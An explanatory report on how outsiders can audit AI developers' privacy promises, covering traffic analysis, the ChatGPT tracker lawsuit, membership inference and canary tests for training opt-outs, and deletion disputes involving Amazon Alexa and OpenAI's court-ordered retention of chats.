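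Several language models read the policy separately, and the tool combines their readings by majority vote. It then lists entries, each with five parts: a type of data, the conditions for collecting it, the purposes for using it, the third parties that may receive it, and the retention period. In OpenAI's policy, for example, the researchers found that the company collects location data when people use its services, uses the data to make answers more accurate, and may disclose them to hosting and customer-support companies.

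While the agent works, a program on the same computer scans the data going in and out for sensitive items and describes each use in the same five parts. The researchers write the test for compliance as

P ⊨ (d, c_col, c_pro, c_dis, c_ret)

Here P is the policy, d is the data item, and the other four variables are the observed conditions of collection, purpose, recipients and retention. The symbol ⊨ means that the policy permits the whole combination. The tool also needs a map of which terms include others, since a policy may mention "contact details" when the agent sends an e-mail address.

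AudAgent's test is stricter than the law on deception. An agent fails the test if it sends a user's location to a weather service that the privacy policy doesn't cover, because nothing in the policy permits the transfer. To prove deception, the FTC would still have to show that the policy's silence was misleading. An alert from AudAgent is therefore a reason to look more closely at what the developer promised.

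The tool's main findings also concern missing promises more than broken ones. Zheng and colleagues report that many policies lack explicit safeguards for highly sensitive data such as Social Security numbers, and that many agents, including some running on Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, did not refuse to process such data through outside tools. AudAgent blocks these transfers even if the policy would allow them, so a block protects the user but does not show that the developer broke its policy.

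The design assumes that the software controlling the agent runs on the user's device. If it runs on the developer's servers, the tool can observe much less.

### The lawsuit over trackers in ChatGPT

In May 2026 a ChatGPT user, Amargo Couture, sued OpenAI in a federal court in California. The *Class Action Complaint* (2026) by her lawyers, Bursor & Fisher, alleges that OpenAI put two common trackers, Meta's Facebook Pixel and Google Analytics, on the ChatGPT website. Its evidence is the kind of recording any user could make.

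ChatGPT gives each conversation a short title, which also appears on the browser tab. In the lawyers' test, someone asked who had won the Super Bowl in 2005. The browser then sent Meta the title "Super Bowl 2005 Winner", along with cookies that identified the person's Facebook account, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT sued over secret data transfers to Meta and Google* (2026). Google received the same title, and the complaint alleges that Google also received a cookie containing the user's Google profile ID and, at login, a hashed e-mail address. Hashing turns an address into a fixed string of characters. Google could hash the addresses it already knows and look for a match, so it wouldn't need to "decrypt" the string, as the complaint asserts it can.

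A chat's title doesn't contain the whole query, and Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, pointed out that ChatGPT generates the titles and may have instructions to keep sensitive details out of them. PPC Land concluded that only internal evidence could settle whether questions about health or money are sent in the same way, but that seems too pessimistic. If the trackers are still running, a tester could enter an invented question about an illness and read the title in the outgoing request. Checking titles sent in the past would require internal records.

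Couture's claims rest on wiretapping and privacy law, not deception, so the central question is whether she consented. OpenAI argues that she did. In August it told the court that its terms and privacy policy "expressly inform users" that it may disclose their prompts to third parties (quoted in MediaPost, *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit*, 2026). By then Couture had amended her complaint to quote OpenAI's marketing, which called ChatGPT a "healthcare ally". OpenAI replied that its policy makes no exception for health or budgeting questions (Drecksler, *OpenAI asks a judge to toss an amended ChatGPT privacy suit*, 2026). The judge tentatively set a hearing for November 2.

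The argument could succeed. Lia (2026), in *Wiretapping Suit Meets Triple Defeat*, concluded from another case that consent based on a privacy policy can still defeat a suit at this early stage. She added that courts expect plaintiffs to show that "highly offensive" information was disclosed, and a question about football hardly meets that standard. A similar suit against Perplexity, an AI search company, has been dismissed, according to Tech Policy Press' *As Companies Monetize AI, Courts Will Weigh In*.

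But OpenAI's defense depends on what its policy disclosed at the time. In its first motion to dismiss, OpenAI pointed to language about "vendors and service providers", according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI asks a federal judge to toss a ChatGPT user's privacy suit* (2026). A reader might well take that to mean companies that work for OpenAI, not an advertising business that uses the data for its own ends. The recordings in the complaint are from April 28, and PPC Land reports that OpenAI first disclosed sharing user information with marketing partners for ad targeting in a policy dated April 30, 2026.

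The FTC could use the same recordings in a deception case, but it would need a statement that the recordings contradict. The complaint also alleges that Meta and Google add what they receive to their ad-targeting data. The recordings don't show this, because it would happen on Meta's and Google's own computers.

### Transfers between servers

Traffic analysis shows only where data go when they leave the user's device. Once a chat reaches the developer's server, the developer can pass it to anyone without the device sending anything more. The dating service OkCupid, for example, allegedly gave users' photos to an AI company this way. Traffic analysis also wouldn't show outside contractors reading ChatGPT conversations, as alleged in a lawsuit reported in Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*.

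Georgiou and colleagues ran into this limit with Rosebud, a journaling app whose policy names OpenAI, Anthropic and Groq as AI providers. The app sends journal entries to Rosebud's own servers, which handle the requests to AI models. It also happens to download a list of the models in use, which included one from Google, a company the policy didn't name. The researchers could not see whether Rosebud had sent anyone's entries to that model, or whose computers it ran on.

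Trackers can also run on a company's servers. The complaint against Perplexity alleged that the company used Meta's Conversions API, which lets a business's servers report users' actions directly to Meta. A developer could therefore remove every tracker from its web pages and pass a traffic test while still sharing the same information.

Users can ask a company who has received their data, and California law entitles residents to know the categories of recipients. But Georgiou and colleagues cite a study that compared the traffic of 109 apps with their developers' replies to such requests, and found that only 36% of the developers who replied disclosed the categories the law requires.

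An outside observer cannot use this method to check whether a developer keeps a promise not to train on chats. The chat has to reach the developer for the model to answer it, and the traffic looks the same whether or not a copy later enters a training set.

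## Testing whether a model was trained on particular data

Once a chat is on a developer's servers, the finished model is the only place an outsider can look for evidence that the developer trained on it. Membership inference is a statistical test of whether a given item was in a model's training data. It relies on models usually predicting a text slightly better after training on it.

### Loss, reference models and false accusations

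A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Its loss on a text measures how poorly it predicted the tokens that actually came:

loss = −(1/n) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ)

Here n is the number of tokens, and each p is the probability the model gave to one token, given all the tokens before it. The loss would be 0.69 if the model gave every token a probability of one half, and 2.30 if it gave every token a probability of one tenth. Training lowers the loss on the training texts, so the simplest test treats a low loss on a text as a sign that the model was trained on it.

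But some texts are easy for any model. A standard legal disclaimer has a low loss whether or not the developer used that particular copy. Better tests therefore add a reference model, ideally one built in the same way but without the text in question:

score = loss of the reference model − loss of the tested model

A high score means that the tested model predicts the text unusually well, given how hard the text is.

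The tester then chooses a threshold and flags every text that scores above it. The true positive rate is the share of training texts that the tester flags, and the false positive rate is the share of other texts flagged by mistake. Lowering the threshold raises both. Researchers often summarize a test by its AUC ("area under the curve"), the probability that a random training text scores higher than a random text from outside the training set. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect test gives 1.

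Anyone who wants to accuse a developer of training on particular chats needs to know the test's false positive rate. If the test flags a third of the chats that a developer never used, a flagged chat is weak evidence to put before a judge, but if it flags only one in 10,000 of them, the evidence is strong enough that the developer should have to explain it.

### Early successes and a flaw in the benchmarks

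The earliest results were encouraging. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, trained a second model to recognize how a classifier's answers differ between its training examples and other inputs. They showed that classifiers built with commercial services from Google and Amazon could be vulnerable to this method. One of their datasets held hospital discharge records, where a person's presence alone is sensitive.

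A survey, *Privacy in Deep Learning* (2020), describes a later attack by Song and Shmatikov that comes close to what an opted-out user would want. They could detect whether a developer had trained on a particular person's texts, using very few queries and without seeing the model's confidence scores. However, they worked with small language models of an older kind, and *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, by Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), reports that such findings don't carry over to today's models.

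Attacks on large language models also looked successful at first, but many of the benchmarks had a flaw. WikiMIA, for example, used Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as the training texts and articles from 2023 onward as the non-training texts. Articles from different years differ in ways that have nothing to do with training. Debeshee Das and two colleagues built a classifier that used only which words an article contained, without using a language model. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the classifier identified 94.7% of the older articles with a false positive rate of 5%. That was far better than the best published attack on the same benchmark.

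Wang and colleagues built a fairer comparison from models whose developers had published the training data, the order in which it was used, and copies of the model saved partway through training. The developers had shuffled the data, so the texts used before a copy was saved come from the same mixture as those used after. In this comparison, none of six known attacks did significantly better than chance against any of the Pythia models they tested, which had 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model).

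Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *OLMo-Detect*, got somewhat better results. They matched training texts with texts not used in training, by wording and, where they could, by date and quality. They then ran 18 attacks on OLMo 2, a family of open models, and the best attacks reached an average AUC of 0.68. Deliberately mismatching the texts changed the AUC by as much as 0.42, so poor matching can make an attack appear to work when it doesn't, or hide that it does.

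Some of the study's texts came from post-training, the later stage that turns a raw model into an assistant. These included real users' conversations with chatbots, which makes the study unusually relevant to developers' promises about users' chats. The simplest of the best methods had an average AUC of 0.67 on post-training data, which is better than guessing but much too weak to support an accusation that a developer trained on one person's conversation.

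### Why an ordinary text cannot supply proof

*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that a better attack would not solve the whole problem. To measure the false positive rate for a particular text, a tester would have to know how the developer's model would have behaved without that text. The direct way to find out is to retrain the model many times without it. An outsider doesn't have the developer's data or exact methods, and couldn't afford the training.

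Testers have tried to get around this by measuring how often their test flags texts that the developer can't have used. Texts written after the model's training cutoff are a natural choice, but they have WikiMIA's problem with dates. Comparing texts from just before and just after the cutoff reduces the difference in dates. But a developer may have collected a given source long before the official cutoff, in which case the texts from just before the cutoff were never in the training data.

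Comparing a published text with drafts that only the author has seen seems more promising, but publishing a text can change the rest of the training data. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a thought experiment in which J. K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random, and "Leo Osborne" was just as likely as "Harry Potter". A model that had never seen the books would still predict the "Harry Potter" version better, because it would have been trained on reviews, fan pages and encyclopedia articles about him.

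This last problem is much smaller for a private chat, which nobody reviews or quotes. But an ordinary chat has no set of alternatives that were equally likely to be written, so the test's false positive rate remains unknown. Other people's chats may also closely resemble it. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that attacks often flag near neighbors of a training example as well as the example itself. They imagine an investigator presenting such a result to a jury, and the accused company discrediting it by showing that the same test also flags similar items the company never used.

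A model's output can sometimes provide better evidence. If a model reproduces a long and distinctive passage after a short, unrelated prompt, the match is unlikely to be a coincidence. Zhang and colleagues estimate the false positive rate as roughly the number of prompts tried divided by the number of equally plausible outputs. A passage of 50 unpredictable tokens has an enormous number of plausible alternatives, so the rate is very low unless a huge number of prompts were tried. The New York Times made this kind of argument when it sued OpenAI, showing that ChatGPT could continue one of its articles word for word.

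Private messages might make better evidence than newspaper articles, since a newspaper's text is copied all over the web and a developer may have picked it up anywhere. But a user can't count on finding a message that the model will reproduce. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains that a model can memorize a text without "regurgitating" it, even when someone tries hard to extract it. Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between how easily they could extract a text and how well membership inference worked on it.

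### What the strongest experiments found

Hayes and colleagues tested whether attacks on language models fail because researchers lack the computing power to train good reference models. They trained more than 4,000 reference models, with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters, and used 128 for each attack. The attack clearly beat guessing, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 under typical training conditions. Doubling the number from 128 to 256 improved the AUC by only 0.2%, so more computing power would not have helped much.

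The tests worked better when a model was trained on each text twice. For a model with 44 million parameters, their AUC rose from 0.620 to 0.744 when the model trained on half the data for two rounds instead of all of it for one.

The most informative experiment so far is by Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They assembled 7,814 pairs of similar documents and chose one document from each pair at random to insert into the training data. They then repeated an official stage of training for OLMo 2 1B, a model with about a billion parameters, on 50 billion tokens. The official model was an almost ideal reference because it had seen the same data in the same order without the insertions.

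The main results cover 4,832 pairs in which the inserted document was new to the model and appeared once. In 85.4% of the pairs, the model's predictions improved more for the inserted document than for its partner. The average difference was 0.0221 per token, which means that a single exposure made each token only about 2% more probable.

That trace is rarely enough to identify a document. The AUC was 0.767, but with the false positive rate held at 1%, the researchers detected only 3.8% of the inserted documents. If a tester screened 100,000 documents at those rates and the developer had used 200 of them, the tester would correctly flag about eight and wrongly flag nearly 1,000.

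Results improved when the researchers adjusted for how noisy each document's score was and set a separate threshold for each type of document. With separate thresholds, they detected 52% of short posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange. Chats may resemble those posts more than they resemble scientific papers, which is encouraging. However, the researchers had a nearly perfect reference model and similar posts that they knew were not used in training. Someone testing ChatGPT or Claude has neither.

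It is much easier to show that a developer used a whole collection. Banaei and colleagues needed only 13 matched pairs for an 80% chance of detecting training at the usual 5% significance level. But the comparison has to be very close, which may limit how much the test helps a user with hundreds of old chats. When they used an earlier published version of the model as the reference, they needed 87 pairs. When they compared StackExchange posts with 13 scientific papers that they had never inserted into the training data, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data more than 99.9% of the time. The model had improved on all such papers because it had been trained on many others like them.

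These results mostly support Zhang and colleagues. A tester can now estimate error rates quite well for an open model with a published training recipe. With a commercial chatbot, the tester would have to guess what the model would have been like without the user's data, and a modest error in that guess can be larger than the effect of the data.

### Canaries with unpublished twins

A tester who plans ahead can plant canaries, which are distinctive pieces of text, in the data before a developer collects it. Canaries help people who record network traffic find their own words in a recording. They can also make membership inference (testing whether a model was trained on particular data) valid, because the tester controls how the canaries are chosen.

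A tester writes a sentence such as "My aunt named her boat the Copper Walrus" in 100 versions that differ only in the boat's name, which a computer generates from random words. The computer picks one version at random, and the tester plants it in the data and keeps the other 99 unpublished. When a new model comes out, the tester scores all 100 versions in the same way and checks whether the planted one ranks first.

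A model that never trained on the planted sentence has no information about which version the computer drew. Only one version can come first, and each was equally likely to be the planted one, so the planted version comes first with probability 1/100 at most. Zhang and colleagues prove the general rule:

false positive rate ≤ k/N

Here N is the number of versions, and the tester claims a detection if the planted version is among the top k. The rule holds for any model, however it was built. The walrus version might happen to rank highly on a model that never trained on it, but that would produce a false positive only if the computer had also randomly chosen that version to plant. The tester therefore doesn't need a reference model or any knowledge of the developer's methods.

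A 1% chance of error is still uncomfortable for a public accusation, so the tester repeats the procedure with 20 different sentences, each with its own 99 twins. If the model has trained on none of them, the chance of four or more first places is at most

P = Σ C(20, j) × 0.01ʲ × 0.99²⁰⁻ʲ, summed from j = 4 to j = 20

where C(20, j) is the number of ways to choose j canaries out of 20. This comes to about 0.00004, or 4 in 100,000. One first place would prove little, since it would occur by chance 18% of the time. Two or more would occur 1.7% of the time, and three or more about once in 1,000 trials.

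The calculation assumes that each draw is uniformly random and independent of the other draws, and that nothing in the training data except the planted sentence itself depends on which version the computer drew. The tester would break these assumptions by choosing a favorite version, using one draw for all 20 sentences, or posting a planted sentence on a website. The test itself could also break them. If the tester types the planted version into the chatbot more often than its twins, and the developer trains on those queries, a later model may learn the planted version from the test.

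It must also be impossible to change the choice afterwards. In *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique*, Li, Eichler and colleagues (2025) have a trusted third party issue the versions and record a cryptographic commitment, which fixes the choice without revealing it. The tester should also announce in advance which models they will test and how many first places will count, because trying 50 models and reporting the best result raises the error rate far above 4 in 100,000.

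A commitment doesn't stop a dishonest tester from planting the same canary somewhere else. For a serious accusation, it would be safer for an independent organization to make the draws, operate the accounts and keep the records.

If the developer did not train on the canaries, the chance of such a result is 4 in 100,000. The chance that the developer is innocent is a different figure, because it also depends on how plausible the accusation was beforehand and on whether the tester made a mistake.

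### Ranking versions without token probabilities

If a developer reveals token probabilities, the tester can calculate the loss on each of the 100 versions and rank them. Commercial chatbots usually return only text, so the tester can instead prompt the chatbot many times with "My aunt named her boat the" and count how often each of the 100 names appears. The planted name ranks first only if it appears more often than every other name. If none of the names appears, none ranks first, so this method can fail to detect training but doesn't raise the rate of false accusations.

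Li and colleagues tested a similar method using invisible characters. They hid marks in documents, each made up of a cue and a reply. They then checked whether a model given text containing the cue produced the reply, and did the same with 99 marks they had never used. In most of their tests, 40 of the 1,000 documents used to fine-tune a model carried the mark. (Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples.) They detected 96.7% of the marks and had no false detections in more than 100,000 attempts with the unused marks.

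The number of marked documents is a serious limitation for a user with one account, because detection was weak for small collections and the researchers designed the method for developers who train on tens of marked documents. They also tested only fine-tuning. They expect the signal may be weaker in large-scale pretraining, the initial training on huge amounts of text, or in reinforcement learning, where a developer adjusts the model by rewarding good answers. Developers may use chats for any of these kinds of training.

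Hiding token probabilities can greatly reduce a test's power. In *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection*, Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang (2026) tried an earlier marking method on Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta. On one dataset, when the test used token probabilities, the chance of getting such a strong result if the model had not been trained on the data was about 8 in a billion. When the test used only the model's text, that chance was 36%, which is no evidence of training.

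Their own method uses only text. They edited 1,000 exam questions so that 250 randomly chosen pairs of words appeared together more often, then looked for those pairs in 20,000 answers from the fine-tuned model. They detected training in 58 of 60 runs at the 5% significance level. The method still worked when marked text made up less than 5% of the fine-tuning data, but one person's chats would be a far smaller share of what a large developer collects. *SLIM* (2026) presents a marking method meant to work for individual data owners too, though its developers tested it mainly on scaled-down models and datasets.

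### Testing a training opt-out

A tester can use the same design to test a promise such as OpenAI's not to train on new conversations after a user opts out. The tester opens two accounts with the same developer, in the same country and on the same plan, and switches training on in one and off in the other before sending any messages. The tester also saves dated copies of the settings and the policy, because a trace in a model can show that the developer used a chat but not whether the user had agreed to that use.

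The tester prepares 40 canaries, each with 99 twins, and assigns 20 at random to each account. The tester then plants the canaries on the same days, in the same kinds of conversation and the same number of times in each account. It makes sense to ask the chatbot to repeat each canary in its reply, since developers often fine-tune a model to produce the replies in a conversation but not the user's messages.

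In the account with training off, the tester must also avoid triggering the policy's exceptions, such as Anthropic's for flagged or reported chats. They shouldn't rate or report a reply, share a conversation by link, or write anything that safety software might flag. The tester can't avoid Google's exception for anonymized data this way.

When the developer releases a model whose training began after the chats, the tester questions it from a fresh account with web search and memory turned off. Otherwise the chatbot might look up a canary in a stored conversation without having trained on it.

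If the tester has decided in advance that four first places count as a positive result, there are four possible outcomes:

| Training on | Training off | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | Strong evidence that the developer broke its promise, unless an exception applies |
| Positive | Negative | The canaries can be detected, and there is no sign that the developer used this opted-out account |
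| Negative | Negative | Almost nothing, because the test may be too weak to detect training |
| Negative | Positive | Still strong evidence of a breach, though the tester should check for mistakes such as swapped accounts |

The account that allows training shows whether the test can detect training at all. If the tester can't detect the 20 canaries in that account, failing to detect the 20 in the opted-out account isn't evidence that the developer honored the opt-out. The developer may not have trained on either account, or it may have trained on both and left traces too faint to find. A positive result in the opted-out account is still valid even if the test finds nothing in the other account, because its false positive rate depends only on the random draws.

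### Why canaries can disappear

Repetition makes the biggest difference to detection. In the experiment by Banaei and colleagues, scientific papers inserted once were detected 6% of the time at a 1% false positive rate. The detection rate rose to 14% for two copies, 41% for four and 79% for eight.

Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) found in *Hubble* that even more copies were necessary when they trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens. They inserted invented biographies and other texts into the training data, each a random number of times. Using loss alone, they got an AUC of 0.538 for biographies that appeared once, 0.897 for 16 copies and 1.0 for 64. The same number of copies left a weaker trace in this model than in one trained on 100 billion tokens, and commercial developers train on far more tokens than either.

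The tester should plant each canary many times. But developers commonly remove duplicates from their training data, which could reduce 64 copies to one. Putting each copy in a differently worded conversation should help against software that removes near-identical documents, though perhaps not against software that removes repeated sentences. Repetition can also get an account flagged for safety review, which would spoil the test at Anthropic.

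Filters can also remove canaries. Random characters are easy to recognize as junk, and a developer that knows about invisible marks can strip them out. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) describes unique canaries that a language model writes to resemble the surrounding data, in that case company e-mails. These canaries should be more likely to survive filtering.

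Personal details are a riskier choice for canaries. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) uses sentences ending in an e-mail address or phone number, with 1,000 unused ones for comparison. This works when the researcher controls the training, but OpenAI says it takes steps to reduce personal information in its datasets, and a filter for that purpose might delete the address or number the test relies on.

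A developer may also rewrite chats before training on them. An invented fact, such as the name of an aunt's boat, is more likely to survive this than an exact string of characters. Wei and colleagues trained models on paraphrased biographies and could still recover personal details from the models. The boat's name is therefore a better canary than a random code, if the rewriting keeps it.

When data is used in training can also affect whether a test detects it. When Wei and colleagues inserted texts only in the first quarter of training, the final model had not memorized them. Banaei and colleagues found that documents inserted early lost about four-fifths of their measured effect by the end of the stage. Later post-training reduced the effect less, leaving 89% of the average. An outsider doesn't know when in training a developer uses chats, or whether it uses them at all.

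None of these problems makes a false accusation more likely. Filtering, deduplication and forgetting remove traces of the planted canary, but they give the model no information about which of the 100 versions the computer drew. A sound positive result from an opted-out account can therefore refute a promise not to train, even though the tester never sees the training set. OpenAI's statement, for instance, makes no exception for small numbers.

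A negative result can't confirm that the developer kept its promise, even when the other account shows that the canaries work. Suppose a software fault sent chats from one in every hundred opted-out users into a training set. A tester with a single opted-out account would have a 99% chance of missing the fault, however good the canaries were. If ten million people had opted out, the developer would have broken its promise to 100,000 of them. Cryptographic proofs of what went into a model, such as those proposed in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), might confirm that the promise was kept, but they need the developer's cooperation.

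## Checking claims about retention and deletion

A canary can reveal that a developer trained on a chat, but not that it merely kept the chat, because a stored copy that never reaches a model doesn't affect the model's answers. A user who deletes a chat sees only that the app no longer lists it. Many systems hide the chat by marking its record as deleted, and a separate program erases the data later.

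By the time a user asks for data to be deleted, copies may be in backups, engineers' logs, a queue for human reviewers or a training set. The deletion program erases those copies only if someone has built it to reach them. Copies without the user's name are especially easy to miss, since a program that searches by account won't find them.

Asking the company for a copy of one's data doesn't help much either, because the company would probably search the same systems it searched when it deleted the chat, and overlook the same ones.

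### The records that would settle it

An investigator with access to the company's internal records would want to see:

- the deletion request, with its date and the chat's identifying number
- a map of every system that receives copies of chats, including contractors' systems
- the deletion program's log for each system, with its failures as well as its successes
- the schedule for erasing backups, and the steps that stop a restored backup from bringing deleted chats back
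- any exception applied to the chat, such as a safety flag or a court order, with the date and the reason
- the contents of each training set, with the date each chat was copied into it
- engineers' reports of past deletion faults

Searching for the data is a better check than reading a log, which can show that a program ran even though the data may still be there. The investigator plants canaries in chats on test accounts, deletes the chats, waits until the promised period has passed, and has the company search every system on the map. The company should also run the same search before the deletion, because finding nothing afterward is evidence of deletion only if the search could find the chats while they were there.

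### Amazon Alexa

The US government's 2023 case against Amazon shows how a company can delete one copy of a user's data and keep another. Amazon's Echo speakers listen for a wake word, usually "Alexa", and then record the request as both audio and a written transcript. By default, Amazon kept both indefinitely and used them to train and improve Alexa. On its privacy settings page, Amazon told users they could "view, hear, and delete" their voice recordings at any time.

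The Justice Department sued Amazon on the FTC's behalf. According to its *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Relief* (2023), until mid-2019 Amazon deleted only the audio when a user deleted a recording. It kept the transcripts in other data stores and continued to use them to improve its products, even though both the play button and the text disappeared from the user's screen.

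Amazon had promised to delete "voice recordings", and it might have argued that a transcript isn't a recording. The complaint alleges that the promise implicitly covered transcripts. It helped the government's case that the text disappeared from the screen, which gave users good reason to think the promise covered it. A chatbot developer could create the same impression if a deleted chat and its uploaded files vanished from the screen but the files stayed on a server.

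Amazon also told users of the Alexa app that they could delete their location data. In February 2018 it discovered that it was keeping some of this data in secondary storage that deletion requests didn't reach. It treated the fault as corrected that October, found the following April that it wasn't, and took corrective action in September 2019. It then found more faults, the last in early 2022. Employees regularly used data from this secondary storage to improve Alexa, and the complaint alleges that Amazon never told the affected users.

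According to the complaint, users also "have no way of determining" whether Amazon has fully carried out their deletion requests. In 2019, advocacy groups complained to the FTC about Amazon's handling of children's data, according to the privacy group EPIC (2023), and Amazon received a civil investigative demand that July. The dated history of failed repairs presumably came from Amazon's own records. Such records can be misleading, since an investigator who stopped at the October 2018 entry would have concluded that the fault was fixed.

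The government charged Amazon with deception over both the recordings and the location data. It also charged unfairness, partly because Amazon hadn't told people that their deletions had failed. A fourth charge was that Amazon violated the Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule, which protects children under 13. More than 800,000 of them had their own Alexa profiles. The rule requires a company to delete a child's data when a parent asks, give parents truthful notice, and keep the data no longer than reasonably necessary.

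Amazon said it kept children's recordings to answer their requests, let parents review the recordings, and improve speech recognition. According to the complaint, answering a request takes a few seconds, and neither of the other purposes requires keeping a recording forever. The FTC said the recordings were valuable for training because children's speech patterns and accents differ from adults'.

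Amazon paid a $25 million civil penalty, but the government had asked for penalties only under the children's rule. Amazon was not separately fined for breaking its promises to adults, even where they concerned the same kind of transcript. A chatbot developer that broke a deletion promise to adults for the first time would usually not be fined either, however many chats it had kept.

A judge signed the settlement in July 2023, with Amazon neither admitting nor denying the allegations. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2023) requires Amazon to delete recordings, transcripts and location data on request, and bars it from using them afterwards to build or improve a model. Amazon may keep using models it made before it processed the deletion. The order doesn't cover transcripts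 that can no longer reasonably be linked to a person, so Amazon could keep a de-identified copy. For ten years, Amazon must record deletion requests and what it did about them, and a vice president must certify its compliance each year.

In advice to other businesses, the FTC wrote that deletion should extend to back-ups and separate databases.

### The order to keep deleted ChatGPT chats

OpenAI's case was different, because a court ordered the company to keep chats it had promised to delete. The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023, and other news publishers brought similar suits. The publishers wanted ChatGPT's logs to see how often it reproduced their articles. OpenAI was erasing deleted chats within 30 days under its usual policy, and in January 2025 the publishers asked the court to stop the erasures.

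The magistrate judge, Ona Wang, at first refused to order "wholesale preservation". She asked whether OpenAI could set deleted chats aside or anonymize them, but four months later OpenAI still hadn't said whether it would do so without an order. On May 13, Wang's *Order* (2025) directed the company to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". The order applied even if a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law might require it.

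Three days later Wang declined to reconsider. In her *Order* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025), she quoted a hypothetical she had put to OpenAI in January, in which a user gets around the Times's paywall with ChatGPT, hears of the lawsuit and has the chats deleted. OpenAI took its objection to the district judge, Sidney Stein, protesting in *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation et al* (2025) that it had to "jettison its commitment" to let users control whether it kept their chats. Stein rejected the objection.

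The order affected people on the Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, and most businesses that used OpenAI's models through its API, which lets other companies' software send requests to a model. OpenAI said the order didn't affect Enterprise and Edu customers, or API customers with zero data retention. So large institutions could still have their chats deleted when ordinary users couldn't.

The duty to keep new chats ended on September 26, 2025, but OpenAI still stored some data dating from April to September. The period probably starts in April because chats deleted up to 30 days before the order still existed when Wang issued it. OpenAI said only a small, audited legal and security team could open the data, and gave no date for erasing it. Someone who deleted a chat in June 2025 therefore couldn't assume in October that OpenAI had erased it.

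### Whether the 30-day promise was false

OpenAI's 30-day promise had an exception for data that the law required it to keep. A court order is such a requirement, so the statement was still true after May 13. *NYT to start searching deleted ChatGPT logs after beating OpenAI in court* reports that Stein made a similar point when he suggested that OpenAI's user agreement allowed it to keep data for a legal process.

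A deception case would have to rest on the overall impression. Many people would take the exception to mean a few chats connected with an investigation, but for more than four months it covered nearly everything that ordinary users deleted. Suppose someone opened a Temporary Chat in late May to ask about a lump or a debt, and the screen still showed the usual assurance with no mention of the order. The FTC could argue that OpenAI knew about the order and left it out, and that mentioning it might well have changed what the person typed. This argument would fault OpenAI for failing to tell users about the order, not for obeying it.

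OpenAI explained the order publicly on June 5, 23 days after Wang issued it. If users had heard nothing before then, that was slow. OpenAI could reply that it was trying to get the order withdrawn and that a notice might soon have been out of date, but it could have explained that in the notice. The Alexa complaint gives only weak support for a duty to tell people when a deletion hasn't happened, because Amazon settled before any court ruled on the point and its failures were its own doing, not the result of a court order.

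To give prompt notice, the company would have needed to post a message within days beside the delete button and on the Temporary Chat screen, where people were relying on its promise to delete chats. A post on the company's website reaches far fewer people. The message should have said which accounts the order affected, from what date, and who could open the stored chats.

OpenAI should also have told users promptly when the duty ended, but it took 26 days, until October 22. That delay did less harm, since anyone who missed the news would have been more cautious than necessary. But the same update disclosed that OpenAI still held chats from April to September, which people who had deleted those chats would have wanted to know.

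### The fight over 20 million chats

The publishers also wanted to read chats that OpenAI had kept in the ordinary way. According to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, they first demanded 1.4 billion. The Decoder reported that they later asked for a sample of 120 million and that OpenAI offered 20 million, which the computer scientist Taylor Berg-Kirkpatrick said was statistically valid.

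OpenAI then resisted handing over the whole sample, but in November 2025 Wang ordered it to produce all the chats. In an objection to her order, OpenAI (2025) argued that, by the publishers' own account, at most 1,200 of the 20 million chats (0.006%) might support their claim that ChatGPT recites articles. Wang declined to reconsider in December, repeating that OpenAI had failed to show how users' privacy was at risk when the chats were de-identified and a protective order restricted their use, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025). Stein upheld her decision in January 2026, according to The National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026).

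OpenAI had handed over a first version in December with more than 19 billion redactions. Wang calculated that this was over a thousand per chat and called the data "unusable". OpenAI produced a version with fewer redactions in January. "De-identified" can therefore describe very different amounts of redaction, which matters for any promise that exempts de-identified chats from deletion.

In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, from before it introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

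In their July motion for sanctions, the publishers (News Plaintiffs, 2026) describe how OpenAI stores chats, drawing partly on testimony from an OpenAI witness. According to the motion, OpenAI first keeps chats in searchable "30-day tables", then deletes them or compresses them for longer storage. The publishers also allege that OpenAI held a separate set of 78 million de-identified chats that it could search, while telling the court that it had no way to search its logs for their articles.

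They further allege that OpenAI kept deleting chats after the May 2025 order. They say it had to replace more than a million chats in the sample of 20 million because it had deleted the ones originally chosen. If so, OpenAI may have broken the court's order by doing roughly what it had promised its users. Some people who read in June that OpenAI was keeping their deleted chats may have had them erased on time.

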